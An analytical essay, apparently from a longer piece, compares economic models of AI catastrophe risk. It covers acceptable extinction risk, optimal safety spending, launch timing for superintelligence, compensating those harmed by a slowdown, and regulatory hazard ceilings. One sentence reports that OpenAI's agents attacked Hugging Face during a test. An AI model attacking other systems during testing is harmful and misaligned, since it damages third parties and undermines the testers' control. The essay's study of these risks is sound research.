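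If growth after the takeover is 30 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, a planner with logarithmic utility accepts up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit falls to 0.28 percent (one passage in their paper misprints it as 0.0028 percent). With a risk aversion of 2, it is about 0.001 percent.

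They also consider dangers that come later. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger instead kept growing as people became richer, the planner would never accept the takeover. In most of their cases with a risk aversion above 1, the planner refuses to build transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe.

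These limits are far lower than Jones's, partly because of risk aversion but more because of the value placed on being alive. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and they don't adjust well-being to match what people pay to avoid dying. Working back from their results gives current consumption of about 47,000 times the subsistence level. If someone spends $47,000 a year, that would put subsistence at one dollar a year.

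As a result, life today in this calibration is already almost as good as it can get, and people have nearly everything to lose. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. With Jones's figure, the planner would accept a risk of up to about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent. At a risk aversion of 2, the same figure would give a limit of about 8 percent. A more risk-averse planner still accepts less risk, but the claim that almost no risk is acceptable depends on a value of life far above what people's behaviour suggests.

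Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption a planner would give up for safety if nobody could stop AI. Even with logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. When consumption grows by 30 percent a year, this delays reaching each level of consumption by only about seven years. If the danger were a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would still give up at least 10 percent of consumption.

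### How much to spend on safety

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. If the risk lies up to 20 years ahead, each person could spread the $100,000 over those years and pay $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output per person.

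Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. By his figures, the disease killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened. Americans gave up about 4 percent of national output by cutting economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

People would pay the $100,000 to remove the whole risk, but safety spending may remove only part of it. Jones's baseline assumes a 1 percent risk that arrives in ten years and that spending can cut by at most half. Spending a year's national output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The optimal levels of spending in his model are as follows.

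| Assumption changed from the baseline | Recommended spending each year (% of national output) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's output removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The planner also values one future generation | 29.5 |

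More effective spending can raise or lower the recommended amount. The planner spends less if money does little to reduce the risk, but also if money is so effective that a smaller sum is enough. Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The recommended amount averaged 8.1 percent of national output, but it was zero for a third of the combinations, mostly because the risk was tiny or money hardly reduced it.

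These recommendations seem to contain an error. According to Jones's figures, removing all the removable risk in the baseline is worth 60 percent of one year's output. Yet spending 15.8 percent of output a year for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's output and removes only two thirds of that risk. The model appears to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

If the model included the cost of all ten years, optimal safety spending would be zero at a 1 percent risk, 8.3 percent of output at a 5 percent risk, and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, so Jones's case for very large spending still holds for people who accept those estimates. For someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent, it now holds only if safety spending is more effective than Jones assumes.

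Safety research could easily be more effective, at least at first. Suppose a programme costs 1 percent of a year's output, or $850 per person, and lowers a risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. It would be worth $10,000 to each person, nearly twelve times its cost. Nobody has measured how much risk safety research removes, so a planner has better grounds for increasing spending modestly and checking the results than for spending 15 percent of output at once.

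Actual spending has been tiny by comparison. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, when companies were spending billions on making AI more capable. The figure is old and surely understates what companies and governments spend now, but even a hundred times as much would be only $5 billion, compared with about $290 billion for 1 percent of US output. Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment "colossal", which is fair if the next billion dollars would noticeably reduce the risk.

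As Jones describes it, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on preventing catastrophes even if it gives future generations no weight.

If each life is valued at $10 million, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance that all 340 million Americans die is worth $3.4 trillion to the people alive today. Counting future generations makes the benefit larger, but a government could justify spending a few hundred billion dollars on that reduction without deciding what it owes to people who don't exist yet.

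### Why the answers differ so much

How much a planner would trade for safety depends most on whether well-being has an upper limit. If it has none, a large enough increase in wealth can justify almost any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and in most of the estimates that Growiec and Prettner cite, risk aversion is above 1, which implies a limit. But those estimates come from people dealing with ordinary changes in income, so they provide little evidence about how much better life would be for someone a thousand times richer.

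The limit might also rise. Houlden reports the economist Philip Trammell's point that people keep inventing new things to buy. The richest person alive a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics. If AI brings inventions of that kind, growth could improve life by more than the one-sixth that Jones's calibration allows.

A lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, can raise or lower the extinction risk a planner would accept from AI. Jones considers a planner with a risk aversion of 2 who is offered infinite consumption. Lowering the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points reduces the highest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent, because longer lives benefit every later generation too. People who care deeply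 about the future can therefore disagree about whether to accept the risk if they expect AI to have different effects on health.

These models also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, since each person faces the same risk in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people see the chance of extinction as worse. A planner who agreed with them would accept less risk than his figures suggest.

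Finally, people disagree about the risk itself. Growiec and Prettner collected estimates ranging from less than 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to more than 95 percent, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. A group of forecasters with strong records gave 0.38 percent. For a planner with a risk aversion of 2, Jones's limits are 4.9 percent if AI brings only faster growth and 29 percent if it also halves the death rate. The forecasters' estimate is below both limits, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 50 percent is above both.

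Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, gave 20 percent, which lies between the two limits. A planner who shares his estimate would adopt AI, rather than forgo it forever, only if it would also lengthen lives. Even then, the planner would wait another year if that lowered the risk by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

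## Who gains and who loses from slowing down

Jones's model of an average person can show that people gain overall from a slower pace, but not that nobody loses. That requires looking at the effects on particular groups: the labs, healthy people, people too ill to wait, people who think there is no risk, and people who do not exist yet.

### Dividing the gains in the three-lab example

In the three-lab example, a lab's payoff is the gain from its own research minus the loss it expects from the research of all three labs. If every lab chooses effort *x*, this comes to 7*x* − *x*²/2. The public gains 3 and expects to lose 5 from each unit of a lab's effort, so its payoff is −6*x*.

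| Effort per lab | Payoff of each lab | Payoff of the public | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (the labs' own choice) | 22.5 | −54 | 13.5 |
| 7 | 24.5 | −42 | 31.5 |
| 5 (the planner's choice) | 22.5 | −30 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 20 | −24 | 36 |

If all three labs cut from 9 to 7, each lab gains 2 and the public gains 12, so the cut is a Pareto improvement without any payments. The labs gain because each benefits from the others' cuts as well as its own. When all three go from 9 to 8, each lab gives up 1.5 in research gains, but its expected loss falls by 3, and 2 of that comes from its rivals' cuts.

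Below 7, further cuts cost the labs more than they save them. The planner's choice of 5 leaves the labs as well off as they were at 9, but only because of the particular numbers used here. If a catastrophe cost the public 6,000 instead of 5,000, the planner would choose 4, and each lab would be 2.5 worse off than at 9. The public would gain 45, so it could pay the labs the 7.5 needed to compensate them all and still keep most of its gain.

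Some people will object to paying companies to stop endangering others. But a Pareto improvement is measured against the current situation, in which labs are free to impose risks. Someone who thinks the labs never had a right to do so can reasonably support a cut in capability research that leaves the labs worse off, though that cut would not make everyone better off.

Labs gain more from a common limit when they are competing to be first. With the prize of 45 described earlier, each lab starts from 10 units, so a cut to 7 raises its payoff by 4.5 instead of 2. The labs would need compensation only if the limit were below 4.

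### People who need medicine sooner

Members of the public also have different interests. Suppose the public consists of healthy people, whose joint payoff is −8*x*, and seriously ill people, whose joint payoff is +2*x* because faster research may bring a treatment in time. Cutting *x* from 9 to 7 means healthy people gain 16 and ill people lose 4. The cut is only a potential Pareto improvement unless healthy people pay ill people at least 4, and both groups gain if the payment is between 4 and 16.

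Everyone might have accepted the cut without a payment before anyone knew who would fall ill, because the public as a whole gains 12. People who are already ill have no reason to accept that argument now.

Money can compensate people for a small extra risk of death. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, a person would accept an extra risk of 0.1 percentage points for about $10,000. This rate can't be extended to a patient whose chance of dying rises from 10 to 90 percent, because money is worth less to someone who will probably die before spending it. For many people in that position, no sum would be enough, though a payment could still make their remaining time more comfortable or provide for their family.

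Medical treatment would be better compensation for these patients, so a government could pay for more medical research or exempt medical uses of AI from the slowdown. But this would help only patients whose treatment doesn't depend on the stronger models that the slowdown delays. The others may suffer a loss that nobody can compensate for.

### How long people alive today should want to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be best for people who already exist. He judges this mainly by the length and quality of their lives. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

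In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch raises that to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching now, with a chance *x* that everyone dies, raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97 percent is worth taking. If a successful launch would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent. These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, but few supporters of a slower pace want to prevent a launch forever.

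Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the yearly rate at which safety research lowers the risk, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Before then, waiting another month saves more expected life by lowering the risk than is lost to ordinary deaths during that month. The table applies his formula to several cases.

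| Risk if launched now (%) | Wait in years if research removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| *Risk low enough to launch* | *69* | *19* | *3.4* | *1.0* |

The longest waits come when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because people gain too little from waiting when progress is slow and the risk soon falls far enough when it is rapid. Bostrom calls most of the waits modest, but a modest wait can last several years. With the takeoff scenario's 75 percent starting risk and learning rate of 0.086 a month, his formula gives a wait of about 3.4 years, by which time the risk is about 2.3 percent. This wait is longer than the "extra year or two" that Amodei asked for.

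The model also overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, because people have 40 years left on average. The actual rate is about one in 130 (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people alive today will die decades from now. At that rate, the optimal wait for a 50 percent risk that halves every year rises from 3.9 to about 5.7 years.

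In Bostrom's model, people who give less weight to later years should wait longer, because most of the extra life lies far in the future. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent raises the best wait from eight months to about 2.6 years. People should also wait longer if each extra year of life is worth less to them than the one before. They should wait less if life after the launch is much better as well as longer.

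### Move fast, then pause

Bostrom then separates the time it takes to build the system from any pause between building and launching it. He expects safety research to be most productive just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help with the work. He expects very rapid progress in the first weeks or months, then fast progress for the next year or so, before the easier problems run out. In many of his cases, the best plan is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before launch.

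In another version of his model, developers test the system as they make it safer, and each test fails with a probability equal to the system's current risk. Developers do best by launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing, which they couldn't do with a launch date fixed in advance.

This advice depends on the system being fairly safe to hold before release. In Bostrom's main model, people face only the usual causes of death while they wait, though he also tries a version in which deaths from those causes become more common. In the takeoff scenario, a pause near the end raises the total risk because the models are so dangerous to keep by then. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a company can't assume that a system is harmless just because it hasn't been released.

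### Who should want to wait less

Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than secure people. The next table shows his model's results for people with different life expectancies, assuming the risk is 50 percent now and halves every year. It compares an immediate launch with one after 3.9 years, the best wait for someone with 40 years left to live.

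| Average years left without AI | Best wait (years) | Chance of surviving an immediate launch (%) | Chance of living until a launch in 3.9 years and surviving it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 50 | 66 |
| 40 | 3.9 | 50 | 88 |
| 60 | 4.5 | 50 | 91 |

People with less than about six years left to live lose from the delay, and everyone else gains. Most people gain a lot, but for a person with a year to live, the chance of survival falls from 50% to almost zero.

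Bostrom argues that the best launch date comes earlier still under a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off. If the worst off are the people with the fewest years left, old people count for more, which favors an earlier launch. If a full life is about seventy years, young people count for more because they have not had theirs yet, and a longer wait becomes better. Bostrom rejects this second view because it may only reflect how poor health in old age is today. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

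The argument about poor people is weaker because, in the model, everyone gets the new treatments. A poor person who faces the same risk of catastrophe but would get the treatments decades later, if at all, has less reason to hurry than a rich person of the same age.

Bostrom also suggests how a pause could last too long. The people who control a launch may usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they personally gain from waiting. Years later, a new group in the same position may replace them and delay again. The people who lose from each delay die and so no longer take part in the debate.

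### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to almost every part of this approach. He finds it striking that Bostrom, a philosopher known for his concern with the far future, would count only people alive today. He calls Bostrom's statement of that limit "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations. Häggström also complains that the analysis measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He guesses, without survey evidence, that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

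Häggström's strongest complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. Consent is a better guide than life expectancy to whether people accept a risk. But majority consent wouldn't protect the minority who are dying, since a healthy majority could vote for a delay that the dying would not survive.

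Several people who discussed the paper online made a related objection, arguing that existing people care about their descendants and about humanity's survival, so a calculation that leaves this out doesn't describe their interests. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the restricted view all things considered, and that philosophers often work out what one view implies before combining it with others. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

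The critics are right that even a small concern for future generations changes the result. One critic changed the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves every year, this change lengthens the wait before launch from 3.9 to 9.6 years and lowers the risk at launch from 3.4 to 0.06 percent.

Another commenter pointed out that the 97 percent limit applies equally to a launch that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years to live. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, but the average shows little about who loses, and hardly anyone would call the result an improvement for everyone.

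A third objection is that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary. The 97 percent limit depends on that figure, but the timing changes little with it. Even if a successful launch let people live forever, the wait would fall only from 3.9 years to 3.8, because the patients who die waiting and the people who would die in a catastrophe lose the same long life.

Bostrom's paper considers other ways to lengthen lives, although commenters also said that he neglects them. It doesn't estimate how likely they are. He notes that if people knew medicine would slow ageing by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would harm them no more than a wait of under ten years does now. Medical research therefore both compensates patients for a slower pace and lengthens the delay that existing people should be willing to accept.

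Häggström's title makes Bostrom's conclusion sound simpler than it is. Bostrom's paper doesn't support full speed in every case, and he says that it doesn't by itself justify any policy. But it does establish that slowing down harms some people, and any claim that everyone would be better off has to account for them.

### People who think the risk is nil

Someone who thinks AI cannot cause a catastrophe sees only losses from slowing down. Suppose all three labs believe this, while the public accepts the example's figures. Each lab would choose 10 units and would expect to lose 4.5 from a cut to 7. The public expects to gain 18 from the same cut. It could pay each lab 5 and still expect to be 3 better off, so everyone would prefer the deal.

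They would prefer it for incompatible reasons. If the public is right about the risk, the cut adds 31.5 to total value. If the labs are right, it destroys 40.5, and the public has paid for protection it didn't need. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that this kind of agreement should not bind an outside observer, because people who want the same thing for different reasons have not given the observer a shared reason to choose it. *Philippe Mongin*, an article about his work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

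*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) offers a test for such cases. It begins with a bet between two economists about the filling of a pillow. Joe is 90 percent sure that the filling is natural, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it isn't. The loser will pay the winner $100, but they have to cut the pillow open to settle the bet, and the winner must spend $50 on a new one. Each expects to make $35, so both want to bet, even though together they are certain to lose $50.

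The belief-neutral test of Brunnermeier and colleagues evaluates a choice under each person's belief and under every weighted average of those beliefs. If the choice is wasteful under all of them, an observer can call it wasteful without knowing who is right. The pillow bet fails this test because the $100 only changes hands and the pillow is lost whoever wins.

A race between overconfident labs can fail it too. Suppose all three labs accept the example's risk figures and compete for the prize of 45, but each thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning. Each lab expects a payoff of 42.5 from racing at 10 units and 39.5 from a common cut to 7 that gives every lab an equal chance, so all three prefer to race. But their estimated chances add up to 150 percent, so they can't all be right. Whoever wins, the three labs together get 105 from racing and 118.5 from the cut, a difference of 13.5.

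The test cannot settle the deal between sceptical labs and a worried public, because the cut adds value under the public's belief but not under the labs'. It adds value only if each unit of effort raises the chance of a catastrophe by more than about 0.056 percentage points, a little over half the example's figure. In a similar case from Brunnermeier and colleagues, Bob thinks the pillow is poisonous and that destroying it would protect the public, so the bet is worthwhile under his belief but wasteful under Joe's. The test can therefore support a slowdown when people disagree about whether the risk is high or very high, but not when some think it is near zero.

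Who gains also depends on whether "better off" refers to what people prefer or to how well their lives go. Mongin points out that a smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for them. Similarly, if the risk from AI is real, a slowdown may make a sceptic better off even if they always oppose it. But anyone who claims this has to defend an estimate of the risk, and can't settle the question by asking people whether they would gain.

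### Before and after the outcome

Even people who agree about the risk will usually regret slowing down. In the three-lab example, the cut from 9 to 7 lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 2.7 to 2.1 percent, so it prevents a catastrophe in 6 cases out of 1,000. In the other 994, the labs end up 12 worse off in total and the public 18 worse off, because they gave up useful research without preventing a catastrophe. The cut is still worthwhile because preventing a catastrophe saves 8,000. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though most of them never have a fire.

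A claim that everyone gains from a slower pace is about people's prospects before the outcome is known. Afterward, some people will nearly always have lost. If a delay postpones a cure, and no catastrophe would have happened without the delay, the patients who died waiting would have lived longer at the faster pace.

Paying compensation only after the outcome is known would make matters worse, because some of the people owed money would be dead and the rest would be asking for it from a public that thinks the delay was pointless. Bostrom warns that people who call for a pause may lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows. In the example, that outcome would prove little, because even at the labs' own pace there is no catastrophe in 973 cases out of 1,000.

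### People who do not exist yet

The pace of AI also affects who will live in the future. A large change in technology alters where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations different people would be alive than if the change had not happened. A person who exists only because AI came slowly is not better off as a result, since they would not have existed otherwise. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Identifying a Pareto improvement requires comparing each person's life under two policies, so strictly it can cover only people who would exist under both.

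If a catastrophe ended humanity, many billions of people would never exist. A person-affecting view counts only effects on particular people who exist or will exist anyway, so never existing is not a loss to those billions. The good lives that would be missing do count on an impersonal view, and may be by far the largest loss. Bostrom showed in earlier work that even very long delays can be best on the impersonal view if they make extinction less likely. People who care about the far future therefore have a stronger reason to slow down, but they cannot call it a gain for everyone in the strict sense.

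Economists usually avoid the problem by comparing generations instead of individuals. They treat the people born in 2080, for example, as one group, whoever they turn out to be. This lets them ask whether later generations could share their gains with people who lose out today.

In *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win*, Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues (2021) modelled 55 overlapping generations to find the carbon tax and transfers that would give all current and future generations the largest equal gain. They found that with the tax alone, current generations would lose up to 0.84 percent of their welfare, while future generations would gain up to 7.54 percent. With transfers, every generation would gain. A government can make such transfers by borrowing to pay people today and taxing later generations to repay the debt.

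The transfers may have to be very large. With climate damage set six times higher in the model, every generation gained almost 5 percent, but some current generations received up to 10.3 percent of their lifetime consumption, and some future ones paid up to 50.1 percent of theirs. *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?* later used a model with many regions and also found that exactly equal gains would require exceptionally high payments from future generations in some regions. Capping every generation's burden at 10 percent still gave everyone a gain of at least 4 percent. Accepting unequal gains can therefore make it much easier to ensure that nobody loses.

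A government could use the same method to compensate people for slower AI progress, borrowing to support workers and patients who lose from the delay. People who live to enjoy safer AI would repay the debt, which would be easier if AI made them much richer. If a catastrophe happened anyway, nobody would repay it, but the recipients would already have benefited from the money.

A carbon tax mainly makes people poorer, and a payment can reverse that, so the comparison with slowing AI works well for lost income. It works badly for people who die before a cure arrives, because money borrowed from future generations cannot give them back the years they lost, though it could pay for research that finds the cure another way.

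### Is restraint by all better for all?

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) writes that universal restraint in AI development "Pareto-dominates" universal acceleration. He argues that if all developers slow down, they reduce the risk, keep their relative positions, give governments time to prepare, and still get the benefits of AI later.

He recognises that a developer who expects to win might prefer to race, and gives three replies: a catastrophe would also destroy the winner, nobody knows in advance who will win, and rivals may soon copy or steal what the winner builds. The second reply is the strongest, because labs that each overestimate their chances can all want a race even though it would cost them money under any estimate of the odds they shared. It doesn't work against a developer who is in fact likely to win and would lose that advantage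 under a common rule. With the prize of 45, a lab with a true 50 percent chance would be 3 worse off under a cut that gave every lab an equal chance. That lab would need either a payment or a rule that preserved its lead.

The first reply depends on how large the risk is. Dasdan cites surveys in which substantial minorities of AI researchers see a real chance of extinction, and infers that the race has a negative expected value even for the winner. The surveys don't show that, because a developer could accept a 5 percent chance of disaster for a large enough prize. He partly concedes this in a "critical caveat" that his claim holds only if the risk outweighs the gains from winning and developers take the risk into account. Even if they don't, he argues, racing wastes money on duplicated research and bidding wars for staff. But employees gain from higher pay and customers may gain from competition,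 so what developers waste is not always a loss to everyone.

Dasdan also gives developers only two choices, restraint or acceleration, so it is unclear how much restraint he has in mind. In the three-lab example, a cut to 7 benefits every lab, but a cut to 4 harms them all unless someone pays them or they were competing for a large prize. His argument is about the competing developers and leaves out people who cannot wait for delayed benefits. If developers face a serious shared risk, some restraint by all of them would probably make them all better off. But slowing down would not make everyone alive better off without compensation, and for some patients no compensation may be enough.

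## What a planner would need to know

The planner in the three-lab example can find the best effort, 5 units for each lab, because every number is given. A real planner would have to estimate those numbers, but it could make fairly large mistakes and still improve on the labs' own choice. In the example, total value falls short of its maximum by 1.5 times the square of the error in each lab's effort. The labs choose 9 units each, which is 4 too high, so any common limit between 1 and 9 is better. A planner would pick a limit in that range if it estimated the expected loss from each unit, minus the public's benefit, at between 1 and 9 (the true figure is 5).

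Estimates of the danger from AI differ by much more than that. Suppose each unit of effort adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, a tenth of what everyone believes. The best level of effort would then be 12.2 units. Without the planner, the labs would still choose 9 units, which would lose 15 in value compared with the best level. The planner would hold them to 5 units, which would lose 78.

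### What anyone knew in 2026

The models described so far take four quantities as given.

| Quantity | What depends on it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard at each level of capability | How much a slower pace could gain | Expert judgment, and incidents that show how models misbehave but give no monthly rate |
| Safety productivity | How much delay it takes to reach a given level of safety | No measurements; the takeoff scenario derives a figure from a judgment |
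| Benefits that companies don't capture | How much the public loses by waiting | Studies of past research in general, whose estimates of the social return range from about two and a half to six times the private one |
| A rival's distance | How much delay a country can afford | The AI Futures Project's judgment that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped |

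Past experience provides little information about the hazard. If a system has run for *n* months without a catastrophe, that record alone gives 95 percent confidence only that its monthly hazard is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence, three years without a catastrophe rule out only a steady hazard above about 8 percent a month. The AI Futures Project gives 1 percent a month for each company as an example of a limit. Confirming that from the record alone would take 25 years without a catastrophe, with the same system running throughout.

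A planner has to fill the gap with expert judgment, which varies enormously. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) reports that roughly half of top AI researchers see at least a 10 percent risk of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. It also cites a 2023 study of experts and forecasters in which the middle half of estimates, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, spanned a factor of about 100.

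The next table lists estimates from earlier sections and shows how far each would fall if safety work halved the hazard. The estimates cover different events and periods, so the comparison is rough.

| Who | Chance of catastrophe (%) | After halving the hazard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's worked example | 75 | 50 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 50 | 29 |
| Samotsvety forecasters | 25 | 13 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20 | 11 |
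| Surveys of AI researchers (medians) | 5 to 10 | 2.5 to 5.1 |
| Forecasters with strong records | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Yann LeCun | less than 0.01 | less than 0.005 |

The same safety work is worth 25 percentage points under the first estimate and 0.19 points under the forecasters' figure.

Safety productivity is even harder to estimate, because it measures how much a month's research lowers the chance of something that hasn't happened. Amodei's claim that today's models make safety research far more productive is some evidence that productivity is rising. Gan calls this claim a reason for optimism, but not a number that a regulator can rely on. Researchers could test whether knowledge carries over by checking if a method developed on one model still works on the next, but that wouldn't show how much the knowledge lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

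### Two promises that depend on one number

People who propose pacing tend to promise to limit both danger and delay. Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is. In the takeoff scenario, he caps the total hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. He also requires that no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake at any level.

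The ceiling requires a certain amount of safety knowledge by the end of the run:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. Step hazard would add to this, but a lab could make it small by advancing slowly.
2. Reducing a hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.84 halvings.
3. A lab that put all its compute into safety research would need 2.94 months for each halving, so it would need at least 17.2 months.
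4. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the 18-month run and 12 months of delay.

Both promises therefore look possible at the productivity fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. If research were half as productive, the same knowledge would take more than 34 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises. The lowest productivity that could work is 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. Below that, moving the pause or reordering the research wouldn't help, because the lab still couldn't learn enough in time.

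This minimum also depends on how quickly the rival could catch up. If the rival needed six months instead of twelve, the lab would have only 24 months, and the minimum would rise to 0.72.

The size of the danger matters if the regulator sets the ceiling as a fixed number. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75 and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the lab would need about 3.6 halvings, and 0.35 of the fitted productivity could be enough. If the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion to the danger, as Gan does when he tries lower probabilities, the minimum would stay at 0.57.

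A monthly ceiling on the hazard also limits the total risk less than it seems to. A lab whose hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 for all 30 months would comply fully and still run a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The policies Gan recommends carry far less risk because their hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end. He notes that a cap on the cumulative hazard would limit the total risk directly.

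### Learning first and developing later

The 17.2-month calculation leaves no compute for building better models, so it shows only what is impossible. To find a plan that works, Gan considers a policy he calls learn-then-replay. For a year, the lab puts all its compute into safety research. Then, as in the slow restart described earlier, it follows its original path a year late with 12.5 percent of its compute and puts the other 87.5 percent into safety research.

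Both promises hold under this policy if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months but lose only 13 percent of the value of five years' services. Computing power and model quality grow so fast in the scenario that the first two years account for about 7 percent of that value. The 13 percent figure greatly understates how hard it would be for a company to survive 30 months without customers, and the calculation leaves out the effect on its ability to buy chips.

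Some versions of the policy are cheaper but require more productive research.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that works (fitted value = 1) | Five-year services lost (%) | Two-year services lost (%) | Catastrophe at fitted productivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 13 | 100 | 2 |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40 percent of compute into safety | 1.00 | 4.1 | 52 | 8 |
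| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual 5 percent for safety | 1.08 | 4.7 | 51 | 9 |

Evidence about safety productivity is therefore valuable even if it doesn't change the research. A regulator that could rule out safety productivity below the fitted value could keep both promises by giving up 4.1 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent. Part of that reduction comes from accepting more risk, though, because the looser policy lacks the stricter one's extra protection when research goes well.

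Learn-then-replay also relies on safety knowledge from weak models applying to strong ones. It needs about 1.2 times the minimum productivity in the baseline, and 2.2 times if early knowledge loses half its value by the end of the run. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, it needs 2.9 times the minimum, because the lab does much of its learning while research is still less productive.

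When both changes happen together, a pause becomes hard to time. Gan tries a looser hazard ceiling of 0.15 a month and a 12-month pause, after which the lab returns to its usual safety effort. The pause meets both requirements only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause lets too much of the knowledge fade before the lab builds the final models, and a later one starts after the hazard has passed the ceiling. The regulator would have about ten weeks to act and would need to know in advance how fast knowledge fades.

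### When waiting shows whether a technology is dangerous

So far, safety research has made AI less dangerous. A planner might also wait to find out how dangerous AI was in the first place.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies a technology that every industry could adopt and that may lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the industries already using it can't switch back. Each year that passes without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, regardless of how many industries use the technology.

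In one numerical example, people initially think there is a 20 percent chance that a new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If the technology is dangerous, it takes 20 years on average to cause one. After 20 years without a disaster, their estimate falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best plan is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up once people are fairly sure it is safe.

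It can be best to adopt a new technology more slowly when it grows faster. In the example, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Every industry should be using the new one after about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, but only after almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

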